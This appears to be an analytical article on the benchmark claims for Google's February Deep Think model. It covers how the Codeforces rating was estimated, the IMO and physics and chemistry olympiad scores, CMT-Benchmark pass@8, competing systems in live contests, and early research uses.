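The strongest models now seem to be close to the exam's ceiling in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts traced 98 problems to a cause and attributed only eight of them to the models. They set aside the 86 questions with errors and, it appears, another 28 for other reasons, which left 116 for re-evaluation. If they had examined every answer marked wrong, eight mistakes in 116 questions would mean an accuracy of about 93%. The same answers would have scored in the 50s under the original answer key.

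Physics is only 9% of the exam, and models may well have more room to improve on the mathematics questions. The organisers' plan for when models reach the exam's ceiling is HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to correct and extend regularly.

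## The 3455 rating on Codeforces problems

Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests and rates the contestants. Google gave the February version of Deep Think 222 problems from past contests and estimated the 3455 rating from its answers, rather than entering it in contests. If accurate, that rating would have placed it eighth among the site's human contestants in early 2026. The margin of error is probably more than 100 points in either direction.

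### How contests and ratings work

A typical round lasts two to two and a half hours, and its problems get steadily harder. For each problem, the contestant writes a program that must give the right output within strict time and memory limits. The site runs the program on hidden tests and reports little more than whether it passed. A program that fails even one test earns no points. Contestants earn more points for solving a problem sooner and lose some for each failed submission before a successful one.

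The hidden tests are much stricter than the few examples printed with a problem. Expert testers look for wrong solutions that might pass, and contestants can "hack" each other by submitting an input that makes a rival's program fail. Every successful hack is added to the final tests, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an independent benchmark made from contest problems.

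Codeforces bases its ratings on the Elo system from chess. If one contestant has rating *r* and another has rating *d*, the first should finish above the second with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*d* − *r*)/400</sup>)

A contestant rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of finishing ahead of them, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%. After each round, the site compares each contestant's place with the place their rating predicted. The site's founder published the rules in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015). If someone expected to come 16th comes 4th, the site takes the geometric mean of the two places, √(16 × 4) = 8, and finds the rating that would have predicted 8th place. It then moves the contestant's rating halfway towards that figure. A small correction stops ratings from drifting upwards across the site.

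Problems have ratings on the same scale. A contestant rated 2600 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2600 during a round, so *d* in the formula can also be the rating of a problem. For Deep Think, with *r* = 3455, the chance of solving such a problem is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(2600 − 3455)/400</sup>) ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. The chance falls to 93% for a problem rated 3000 and to 50% for one rated 3455.

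Gemini 3 Pro's rating was 2512, 943 points below Deep Think's. By the same formula, Deep Think's expected score in a direct match is 99.6%, so Gemini 3 Pro would finish ahead about once in 230 contests. The gap again includes the effect of the change of base model, and Google's results for the February version include no Codeforces rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro that would separate that effect from the effect of Deep Think itself.

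### Estimating a rating from past problems

Zheng and colleagues estimate a model's rating by running the formula backwards. They know each problem's rating and whether the model solved it, and they look for the value of *r* that makes those results most likely. Apart from one adjustment, this is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number:

number solved = Σ 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*d<sub>i</sub>* − *r*)/400</sup>)

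where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the rating of problem *i*. A model that solves nine out of ten problems rated 3000 gets a rating of 3382. If it solves eight, it gets 3241, and if it solves all ten, the formula gives infinity. The adjustment prevents that last result. Zheng and colleagues assume in advance that ratings follow a bell curve around a typical value, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle.

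*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates where a model would have placed in each past contest. It counts the model's points and penalties, ranks it among the human contestants, and solves for the rating that would have predicted that place. Before one round in 2015, a contestant rated 3503 had an expected place of about 1.7, and one rated 3029 about 10.7. To get 3455 by this method, a model would have to finish roughly second consistently in fields like that one.

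Placing a model in the standings requires an assumption about how quickly it submits solutions. Quan and colleagues assume that a model submits everything within the first minute, because the models they tested took far less time than people. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating, and they avoid this by ignoring speed. The first-minute assumption would be especially generous to Deep Think, which is designed to spend a long time on hard problems.

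### What Google disclosed about the test

According to Google DeepMind's methods document, the company took all Codeforces contests from April to October 2025 and kept the 222 problems that clist.by, a site that tracks programming contests, rated above 1500. Google gave the model a single attempt at each problem and computed the results itself. The models had no tools, according to the results table, so Deep Think apparently had to write its programs without running them.

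The document doesn't include the number of problems solved, how that number was converted into a rating, or any time limit per problem. It also doesn't specify whether slow answers or failed submissions lowered the score, or how Google judged the programs. Codeforces would have judged them the same way it judges people's submissions, but tests from another source could easily be too lenient.

The choice of tests can greatly affect which programs are judged correct. Quan and colleagues cite figures for CodeContests, an older collection of contest problems, showing that about 4% of the programs that passed all its tests were still wrong and about 42% were too slow. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest system that writes its own tests before it submits anything. In a check on 50 real Codeforces problems, only 42 of the 50 programs that passed the system's basic tests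 also passed the official ones. Tests designed to break each program raised this to 48.

Other developers have published much more about how they got their ratings. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, covers 40 contests from January to July 2025. It allows eight submissions per problem, deducts the expected penalties and lists the model's estimated rank and rating in each contest. Google could have published a similar table without revealing anything about how Deep Think works.

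The details Google disclosed suggest a fairly strict test. People can correct a failed program and resubmit it for a small penalty, but Deep Think had only one attempt. It also couldn't compile a program or run it on the examples in the problem statement. These restrictions can lower a model's rating by hundreds of points. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for its model o4-mini, which could use a terminal and make several attempts. Zheng and colleagues tested the same model without a terminal, at its medium reasoning setting, and got 1793 with one attempt and 2334 with ten. They attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools. A model with a terminal can fix its syntax errors and write a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a faster one.

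Even though Deep Think can explore several solutions within its single attempt, these terms are tougher than the ones OpenAI used for o4-mini.

### How much depends on a few hard problems

A model this strong solves nearly all the easy and medium problems, so its results on them can't distinguish a rating of 3300 from one of 3600. Google has published only the minimum difficulty of its 222 problems, which is 1500, so the mix below is invented to show how the estimate behaves. About one problem in seven in this mix is rated above 3000, which is probably not far from the real share.

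| Problem rating | Number of problems | Chance of solving each at 3455 | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 130 | 99.98% | 130.0 |
| 2600 | 60 | 99.3% | 59.6 |
| 3100 | 20 | 88.5% | 17.7 |
| 3500 | 12 | 43.6% | 5.2 |
| All | 222 | | 212.5 |

With this mix, a rating of 3455 means solving 212 or 213 problems, and one more or one fewer changes the rating by about 30 points. The standard error is

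400 / (ln 10 × √(Σ *P*(1 − *P*))) ≈ 174 / √5.44 ≈ 75 points

The term *P*(1 − *P*) is close to zero for a problem that the model is almost certain to solve, and largest for one it has a 50% chance of solving. The 32 hardest problems therefore provide more than 90% of the information about the rating. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 3305 to 3605. The real range could be somewhat narrower or wider, depending on how many very hard problems Google used.

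For a fixed set of problems, this method bases the rating only on the total score, so a careless mistake on an easy problem lowers the rating as much as a failure on the hardest one. Google dropped every problem rated 1500 or below, which removed some chances for careless mistakes. This probably helped Deep Think a little, and it would have helped weaker models more.

The ratings of the hardest problems are also uncertain, because very few people solve them. Codeforces rates problems from 800 to 3500, so under its ratings a model gets no extra credit for solving a problem much harder than 3500. A commenter on a Codeforces post by Noobish_Monk preferred clist's ratings, which have no such limit and seem less sensitive to one unusual contestant solving a problem that no one else solves. Google used clist's ratings to select the problems, but it hasn't confirmed that it also used them to calculate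 the 3455.

Even if Deep Think's rating is off by 200 points, it would still lead Gemini 3 Pro by more than 700, provided that Google evaluated both models the same way.

### Comparison with human contestants

Codeforces calls anyone rated 3000 or above a legendary grandmaster. Li and colleagues put Deep Think in 8th place, though the exact rank changes from round to round. Benjamin Qi, who competes as Benq, seems to have led the site at about that time with 3792. The rating formula gives a contestant rated 3455 about one chance in eight of finishing above Qi. Gennady Korotkevich and Lingyu Jiang have had ratings above 4000, so 3455 was well short of the human record. The range of 3305 to 3605 runs from outside the top ten to around fourth place.

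An estimated rating differs from one earned in live rounds. A person reaches 3455 by doing well in many rounds, on problems nobody has seen before. *Solvita* (2026) rates an AI system by placing it in past standings, and does not claim the result is an official rating, because official ratings depend on the site's own updates and its rules about who can take part.

The time limit is probably the biggest difference. A problem's rating reflects how people did during a contest, when they had several other problems to solve in the same two hours or so. Some people who failed a problem rated 3400 might have solved it if they'd had a whole afternoon. Google may have let Deep Think work on each problem separately for as long as it needed. If so, 3455 measures which problems it can solve, not how it would place in a contest.

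Some human Codeforces ratings may reflect help from AI models. Nobody supervises contestants, and the site did not ban AI tools during rated rounds until September 2024. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the site cannot check whether people comply. However, the same study found that contestants who rely on AI without having the skill themselves tend to lose rating points.

A person and a model with the same rating can also be good at different things. The Elo formula assumes that the chance of solving a problem depends only on its difficulty, but Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings varied far more between types of problem than people's did. o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems involving "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and only 37% of those involving segment trees, a complicated data structure. Its rating was still higher on the segment tree problems,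 at 2495 compared with 1923, because they were much harder. Its lowest rating, about 1500, was on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judge.

Zheng and colleagues also had olympiad medallists compare 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more mistakes than the people did in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. The study tested models from 2025, and Deep Think may well no longer show this pattern. Google has not published a breakdown by type of problem that would show whether it does.

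### Whether the solutions had leaked

Codeforces contestants and organisers publish solutions soon after a round ends, and all 222 problems had been public for at least three months when Google announced the result. Google DeepMind's methods document doesn't give the model's training cutoff date, so it can't rule out that the model was trained on the problems or their solutions. Deep Think had no tools, though, so it couldn't look up solutions during the test.

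Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025 after the last of these contests, scored only 2512, so solutions on the public web were evidently not enough by themselves to produce a top rating. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months later and could have had more of those solutions in its training data. A month-by-month breakdown of Deep Think's results would help. If it did much better on the April problems than on the October ones, memory would be a likely explanation.

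LiveCodeBench Pro avoids most of this problem by collecting each question while the contest is still running, before any solutions are public. It had 584 problems by late April 2025. No model that Zheng and colleagues tested then solved any problem rated above 3000 in one attempt without tools. The best of them, o4-mini-high, solved 53% of the medium problems and had a rating of 2116, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1992. A genuine 3455 would mean that Deep Think could solve most problems of a kind that none of the tested models had solved ten months earlier.

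The ratings of the three leading models in that study fell sharply on the newest contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds, ending at around 1400. Zheng and colleagues suspect that organisers had begun writing problems that are unusually hard for models, to discourage cheating, though contest styles may just have changed. If organisers kept doing this through 2025, the problems Google used were harder for a model than their ratings suggest. That would make Deep Think's result more impressive, unless leaked solutions explain it.

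### Results in live contests

An earlier model, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had already done very well on problems that could not have leaked. On 4 September 2025, it attempted the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading competition for university teams. Lin and Cheng report that it worked online under the contest's rules, starting ten minutes after the 139 human teams and with the same five-hour limit. It solved ten of the 12 problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. It would have placed second, and only the top four teams won gold medals.

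One of the ten was a problem that no university team solved. It asked for the best way to open a network of ducts so that liquid would fill a set of reservoirs as fast as possible. Each duct could be fully or partly open, so there were infinitely many settings to consider. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, so that a standard method could compute the best setting for those priorities. It used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to turn the task into finding the priorities that limited the flow most. It found them with nested ternary searches, which locate the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve by repeatedly discarding part of the range. At least one university team solved each of the two problems that Gemini missed.

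The ICPC confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Unlike the February version in the Codeforces test, that system could run its programs before submitting them. The result shows that Google could match the best university teams under time pressure five months before the upgrade, but not how the February version would have done in the same conditions.

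OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the same finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The missing GPT-5.2 score is a serious gap in Google's comparison because OpenAI had the best contest record of Google's rivals. Google was probably right not to count the failed connections as wrong answers, but without a GPT-5.2 score, the 3455 rating can't show that Deep Think was the best model at contest programming in February 2026.

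Other AI systems soon outperformed the best human competitors in live contests. Li and colleagues at the company DeepReinforce entered their system, GrandCode, in three Codeforces rounds in March 2026, despite the site's ban on AI. It finished first in all three and solved every problem. Two of the rounds were meant for lower-rated contestants, but the third was open to everyone and drew some of the site's strongest. GrandCode finished that round's problems in an hour and 41 minutes, with two and a half hours allowed. Unlike Deep Think, which is a general mode, GrandCode was built specifically for programming contests.

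An OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, an invitational contest in Japan for the world's top programmers. It had no internet access and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. It failed one problem repeatedly and needed about three hours to solve it. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, which was around the time of the Deep Think upgrade.

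The chip company NVIDIA then entered a system called Ultra-CC in the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that it competed live, with the same time limits, submission system and internet restrictions as the students. It scored 535.4 points, while the top student scored 498.27 and a gold medal required about 361. The researchers had adapted the system to this contest, but their general method averaged about 522 over several later runs. By then, a 3455 rating on past problems no longer looked surprising for a leading model, although nobody outside Google had reproduced Deep Think's result.

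## Olympiad and theoretical physics results

The international science olympiads are annual contests for teams of school students. Google tested the February version of Deep Think on the 2025 papers in mathematics, physics and chemistry and described all three results as gold-medal level. In mathematics, its average score over four runs was just below the gold cutoff, though at least one run must have reached it. In physics and chemistry, it took only the theory papers, while students also do practical work.

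Google also reported 50.5% on a set of research-level physics problems. That is a pass@8 score, so the success rate for one attempt could be much lower.

### From silver to gold in mathematics

Students at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) take two four-and-a-half-hour exams on consecutive days. The six problems are worth seven points each, 42 in all, and students must write complete proofs. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into languages that a computer can check, and the systems then took two to three days.

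In July 2025, a specially trained version of Gemini Deep Think solved five problems perfectly at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. IMO coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students' work. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, told Google that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

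Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the coordinators certified only the answers, not the system that produced them. According to SpaceDaily, the organisers could not verify how much computing power the AI companies had used or whether people had helped. OpenAI also scored 35 points that month, but it had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that Deep Think's gold was less of a leap than it seemed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, had solved one of the problems when allowed the best of four attempts. Models available in March had also shown much of the ability needed for the American olympiad. On this view, Deep Think reliably used skills that existing models had. That may be right, but reliability was a large part of what those models lacked. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competition problems,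 reports that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO.

The faster version that subscribers got in August 2025 scored 60.7% on the same problems, or 25.5 points, which Google DeepMind graded as bronze.

| System | Score on IMO 2025 | Points out of 42 | Medal for that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special version of Deep Think, July 2025 | 83.3% | 35.0 | Gold |
| February version of Deep Think | 81.5% | 34.2 | Silver |
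| GPT-5.2 | 71.4% | 30.0 | Silver |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, subscribers' version | 60.7% | 25.5 | Bronze |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 attempts | 31.6% | 13.3 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.3% | 6.0 | None |

Gemini 3 Pro's much lower score here is not directly comparable with that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score comes from MathArena and reflects the best of 32 attempts, while Google averaged Gemini 3 Pro's runs.

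The February upgrade gave subscribers a mode that scored almost as well as the special model from seven months earlier, and nearly nine points higher than the version they had in August.

### Whether 81.5% is a gold medal

Google ran the February version on the six problems four times and averaged the results. Independent experts graded the proofs using reference solutions. The average score was 81.5%, or 34.2 points.

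According to the IMO's *Results* page, the 2025 cutoffs were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. Deep Think's average was therefore in the upper part of the silver range. Of the 630 students, 72 won gold.

The gold medal cutoff of 35 points equals five full solutions, so a student who scored zero on the sixth problem could not lose a point anywhere else without dropping to silver. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that all three British gold medallists scored seven on each of the first five problems and zero on the sixth. Nobody on the British team scored a point on that problem.

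Deep Think's average was below the gold cutoff, but between one and three of its four runs must have reached gold, provided the experts gave whole marks, as the olympiad does. The four runs were worth 4 × 42 = 168 points in total, and 137 is the only whole number of points that rounds to 81.5%. Four runs that all missed gold could have earned at most 4 × 34 = 136 points, and four gold runs would have earned at least 4 × 35 = 140.

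Google has not published the marks for individual runs. They could have been 35, 35, 35 and 32, for example, which would be three golds and a silver, or 42, 32, 32 and 31, which would be one perfect paper and three silvers.

Google wrote that Deep Think reached gold-medal-level performance on the 2025 IMO. That is accurate for its best run, but a student gets only one try. Judging by these four runs, Deep Think had between a one-in-four and a three-in-four chance of producing a gold-level set of answers in a single attempt at the whole paper. Google's methods document doesn't give a time limit for the test.

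The gold cutoff also varies by year (it was 29 in 2024 and 32 in 2023), so the model missed gold by less than a point in 2025 partly because of that year's exam. Its 34.2 average is a better guide to its ability than the medal colour.

### Physics and chemistry without the practical

The February version averaged 87.7% on the three physics theory problems from 2025 and 82.8% on the nine chemistry theory problems, over eight runs of each set.

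Human contestants' medals in physics and chemistry also depend on practical work. Physics Today's *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* (2026) describes the physics contests as a mixture of theoretical and experimental problems. A language model can't set up apparatus or carry out a titration, and Google claimed gold-level results only on the "written sections".

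The meaning of gold for a written section is less clear, because officials award medals on a student's total score. A written score alone can be called gold only if someone sets a separate cutoff, and Google did not publish the cutoff its experts used.

Suppose, for illustration, that theory carries 60% of the marks and gold requires 70% overall. Deep Think's theory results would be worth 52.6 marks out of 100 in physics and 49.7 in chemistry. With no marks for the practical, it would miss gold by 17.4 marks in physics and 20.3 in chemistry. A student with the same theory results might well win gold, because they would need around half of the 40 practical marks in either subject.

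Deep Think appears to have done as well on theory as students who win gold medals. This is impressive, but the result doesn't measure the skills needed for a practical exam, such as taking careful measurements or noticing a faulty instrument.

The theory papers were also much easier than the mathematics paper for ordinary models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3% in physics and 69.6% in chemistry, compared with 14.3% in mathematics. Deep Think led it by 67 points in mathematics but only 11 in physics and 13 in chemistry. One likely reason is that a physics or chemistry problem leads the solver through a series of smaller questions, each with its own marks, while an incomplete proof often earns very little.

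The score is averaged over eight runs but still depends on only three physics problems, and a different set of three could easily have produced a noticeably different score.

### Gemini as the marker

Gemini marked the physics and chemistry answers by comparing them with reference solutions. Independent specialists confirmed the gold-medal level, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain in its methods document whether the specialists marked every run themselves or checked the percentages.

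Google had little reason to leave the marking to a model. Eight runs of three physics problems produce 24 solutions, as many as the experts marked in mathematics. Chemistry adds another 72 solutions, which a few chemists could mark in days.

A model that grades answers from its own model family might accept mistakes it would have made itself, or prefer answers written in its own style. The reference solutions reduce the first risk, because the grader can compare an answer with a correct one instead of solving the problem again. However, they may also lead it to deduct marks for a valid method that differs from the reference.

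Google's scores provide some evidence against strong favouritism. GPT-5.2 outscored Gemini 3 Pro in chemistry, 72.0% to 69.6%, and was slightly ahead on the research-level physics problems, which Gemini also judged. A heavily biased judge would probably not have produced those results, but a smaller bias could still have affected Deep Think's exact scores.

The size of the effect depends on how often the marker gives credit that an answer hasn't earned. Let *t* be the share of marks the model deserves, *a* the share of undeserved marks that the marker awards anyway, and *b* the share of deserved marks that it withholds. Then

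reported score = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

Suppose the marker gives every deserved mark but also some undeserved ones. If it awards a quarter of the undeserved marks, the reported physics score of 87.7% corresponds to a true score of 83.6%. If it awards half of them, the true score is 75.4%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's reported score. Averaging over eight runs wouldn't correct this, because the marker would make the same kind of mistake each time.

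Google has not published an error rate for Gemini on these papers. Error rates measured elsewhere vary widely with the task. When experts re-graded 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they attributed only four mistakes to the automatic grader. That grader had an official answer for comparison, and the experts seem to have looked mainly at answers it had marked wrong, so they could have missed wrong answers that it had marked correct. Models do much worse without an answer key. In the mathematics tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-Next chose a wrong answer 21% of the time when one of its own candidates was correct.

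Marking an olympiad derivation probably falls between those two tasks. The marker has a reference solution, but it must also award partial credit for reasoning that goes wrong halfway. An error of several percentage points in Deep Think's scores would not be surprising, but it probably would not change the overall conclusion, because human specialists agreed on the gold level.

### Problems that were already public

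Students sat the 2025 mathematics papers on 15 and 16 July, almost seven months before Google released the February version. By then, solutions to all six problems were online, including the special Deep Think's proofs, which Google published with its July announcement. The new model could have been trained on those proofs.

The February result is weaker evidence than the July one, because the problems were new in July. For this reason, *MathArena* tests models on each competition's problems when they are released.

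Two clues in the scores suggest that Deep Think was not mostly reciting published solutions. As on Codeforces, Gemini 3 Pro did badly even though it came out after the contest, so public solutions alone were not enough. Deep Think's average was also just under five full solutions, about what a strong student would score without solving the sixth problem. A model that was mostly reciting published proofs should have done well on that problem too. Neither clue is conclusive, because Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had newer training data and Google did not publish Deep Think's marks for each problem.

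A better check would have been to give the February version a new olympiad exam, or variants of the 2025 problems changed enough to require new proofs.

### CMT-Benchmark

Condensed matter theory explains how large numbers of interacting particles produce properties such as magnetism and superconductivity. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 original problems in the field, written by an international group of professors and postdoctoral researchers. They chose questions that they would expect a strong graduate student or research assistant to answer. One member of the group also works at Google Research.

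The writers could try each draft on four models, three of them from Google, and revise it until the models failed. A second expert then checked the problem and its solution. Most of the problems concern the field's main methods of calculation. An answer can be a number, a formula, a choice from a list or an expression made of quantum operators, and there is no partial credit.

One of the published examples concerns a triangular lattice of spins, which behave like tiny magnets that can point in any direction. The bonds along one axis differ in strength from the others. The solver has to count the Goldstone modes at absolute zero, first when the bonds favour neighbouring spins pointing the same way and then when they favour opposite directions. A Goldstone mode is a wave in the pattern of spins that needs almost no energy when its wavelength is very long.

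The answers are one and three. They depend on which rotations change the pattern:

1. In the first case, all the spins line up. Turning the whole system around their shared direction changes nothing, but turning it around either of the other two axes does.
2. Those two rotations might suggest two waves. In a lined-up magnet, however, a spin that tilts one way also begins to swing the other way, so the two motions merge into one wave.
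3. In the second case, the spins on a triangle can't all be opposite to one another, so they settle into directions that don't lie along a single line.
4. Every rotation now changes the pattern, and each of the three independent rotations produces its own wave.

A solver who applies the usual rule of one wave per broken symmetry would answer two for the first part and fail the whole problem. Pan and colleagues found that models often made this kind of mistake, recognising a textbook topic but missing the detail that made the problem different. Some models predicted that a magnet would spontaneously break a symmetry that its equations did not have.

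GPT-5 did best of the 17 models tested in 2025, solving 30% of the problems in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14%, and 18 problems were not solved by any model.

### What 50.5% in eight attempts means

The February version's 50.5% can't be compared with GPT-5's 30%, which is a pass@1 score. Google also used Gemini to grade the answers, whereas Pan and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether two formulas are equivalent.

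If *p* is again the chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one success in eight tries can't be lower than *p*, and it can't be higher than 8*p*:

*p* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup> ≤ 8*p*

The same limits hold for the averages over all the problems, so

pass@8 / 8 ≤ pass@1 ≤ pass@8

With a pass@8 of 50.5%, Deep Think's single-attempt rate could be anywhere from about 6.3% to 50.5%. It would be about 6.3% if Deep Think succeeded only once in eight attempts on each problem it solved, and 50.5% if it succeeded on those problems every time.

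If every problem were equally hard, the single-attempt rate would be 8.4%, but the problems differ in difficulty, which raises the rate. As a rough guide, GPT-5's score on FrontierMath for one run was about two-thirds of its score for eight. The same ratio would put Deep Think at about 34% on CMT-Benchmark, though this is only a guess because the tests and models are different.

The single-attempt rate matters more to a physicist than the published score, because Google had an answer key to identify any correct attempt among the eight.

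The 50.5% figure is a little odd because one set of eight attempts at 50 problems would give a multiple of 2%. Google probably averaged several sets, as it did with other small tests, or estimated pass@8 from a larger number of attempts. The limits above apply in either case.

Deep Think led GPT-5.2 by 9.5 points, or fewer than five problems. That is about one standard error of the gap, by the same calculation as for ARC-AGI-2. The result suggests that Deep Think was better at this kind of physics, but the evidence is not strong. The problems had also been public on Hugging Face for about four months.

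### The 2026 olympiads

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points. It was the lightest model in its family, and RedNote planned to release it openly. Huawei also reported full marks for its assistant, Celia.

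The companies had to submit their answers by a deadline and received the problems only after the students had finished, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The models could not have learned the answers in advance, whereas Deep Think could have in February. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. Five did in 2025, when Google's and OpenAI's models both scored 35 points.

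Huawei also entered Celia in the theory part of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad, where it scored 28.6 out of 30 (95%). The olympiad's secretariat called this a "historic milestone" and the first successful participation of generative AI in the theory contest. The figures come from a promotional article, 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), which reports that Celia answered the same questions as the students and was marked by the official standards. The three problems included relativistic scattering, repeated reflections of light and a magnetic cooling cycle. Celia had to interpret diagrams as well as text, and it used symbolic computation to avoid algebra mistakes.

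Celia's score is higher than Deep Think's 87.7%, but the two systems took exams from different years, which can differ in difficulty. Like Google's comparison with gold medallists, Huawei's is incomplete because Celia did not take the experimental part.

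## The laboratory and engineering uses Google presented

The three early users in Google's announcement applied the February version of Deep Think to problems from their own work. Unlike the benchmarks, these tasks had no answer key. Google described each task in a few sentences, without data or a paper, so outsiders know little about what the users asked, how many times they tried or how they checked the answers.

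### A flaw in a mathematics paper

Lisa Carbone of Rutgers University studies infinite-dimensional Lie algebras, which describe symmetry. A symmetry is a change that leaves an object looking the same, such as any rotation of a sphere. Every rotation can be built up from tiny turns around three axes. A Lie algebra records such tiny changes and how they interact. The Lie algebra of a sphere's rotations has three dimensions, while the ones Carbone studies have infinitely many.

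*Symmetries of Borcherds algebras* (Carbone, 2026) reviews the best-known example, the Monster Lie algebra. It is named after the Monster, a finite collection of about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> symmetries. In the 1970s, mathematicians noticed that 196,884, which appears in an important function from number theory, is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster can act non-trivially. Richard Borcherds proved in 1992 that this was not a coincidence, using the Monster Lie algebra and a theorem from string theory.

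According to Google, physicists need the structures Carbone studies to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. That is a distant goal. Related algebras appear as symmetries in some string theory models, but the models Carbone describes have one dimension of space and one of time. A proposed link to quantum gravity in three dimensions is still a conjecture.

Errors are easy to miss in this field because familiar steps can fail in infinite dimensions. To get from a tiny change *x* to a full-sized one, mathematicians use the series

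exp(*x*) = 1 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *x*<sup>3</sup>/6 + …

If *x* means "differentiate" and the series acts on a polynomial, the series stops, because repeated differentiation eventually gives zero. But if *x* means "multiply by *z*", applying the series to the number 1 gives 1 + *z* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2 + …, which never stops and so isn't a polynomial. In *Prosummability in Kac-Moody groups*, Ali, Carbone and colleagues (2026) handle a much harder version of this problem by enlarging the space to contain the infinite sums they need. Carbone and Jurisich (2026), in *A Magnus group construction for a class of Borcherds algebras*, use a different construction, which works only if no two of certain basic elements are at right angles, in an algebraic sense. A proof could omit this condition, or wrongly assume that an endless series stops, and still look correct line by line.

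Google hasn't said whether the flaw Deep Think found was of either kind. It also hasn't named the paper, its authors or the journal, so outsiders can't tell whether the flaw invalidated the main theorem or left a gap that a few lines could fill. Both papers above date from January 2026, but nothing connects them with Google's example, and Ali and colleagues thank three mathematicians for their help without mentioning AI. There seems to be no published correction that credits Deep Think and no written account by Carbone.

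The claim is still plausible. A specialist can check a reported flaw much more easily than find one, because only the step in question needs examining. If nobody had noticed the flaw before, the model could not have learned about it in training, which is an advantage over public benchmark problems. Referees often don't check every line, so it is not very surprising that the paper passed peer review.

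Deep Think's usefulness as a reviewer depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms, which Google doesn't mention. If serious flaws are rare, even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise more false objections than real ones, and in a field like Carbone's each objection might take days to check.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more than one paper, but a conference can supply enough. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, describe a related Google tool that checks papers before authors submit them. Google tried it out for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

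### A recipe for growing crystals

The Wang Lab at Duke University used Deep Think to improve its method of growing a complex crystal. According to Google, Deep Think designed a recipe for growing thin films larger than 100 μm (about the width of a human hair), a size that was hard to reach with earlier methods. The figure presumably refers to the films' width, not their thickness.

The laboratory probably belongs to Haozhe "Harry" Wang, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering. In Duke Engineering's *Duke's Semiconductor Game Changers* (2026), an interview published three days before the release, Wang describes research on semiconductors only a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulfide. Wang says quality and yield are among the biggest challenges because even a few atomic-scale defects can badly degrade performance. The laboratory was already using AI to examine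 materials and identify defects, though Wang doesn't mention Deep Think.

To grow such a crystal, researchers typically heat the ingredients in a furnace until they vaporise, and a stream of gas carries the vapour over a flat surface. Atoms settle there and gather into small islands, which spread until they merge, according to an R&D World report on ultra-thin films. If the atoms in two neighbouring islands line up differently, electrons do not easily cross the boundary where the islands join. A large film made of many small crystals is therefore usually worse than a single crystal of the same size.

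Large crystals need room to grow, so the grower has to limit how many islands form. If islands start about 10 μm apart, there are roughly 10,000 per square millimetre, and they collide when they are about 10 μm wide. For crystals to reach 100 μm, that number has to fall to about 100. A grower can try to reduce it by supplying the vapour more slowly or raising the temperature, but either change can cause problems such as very slow growth or damage to the material.

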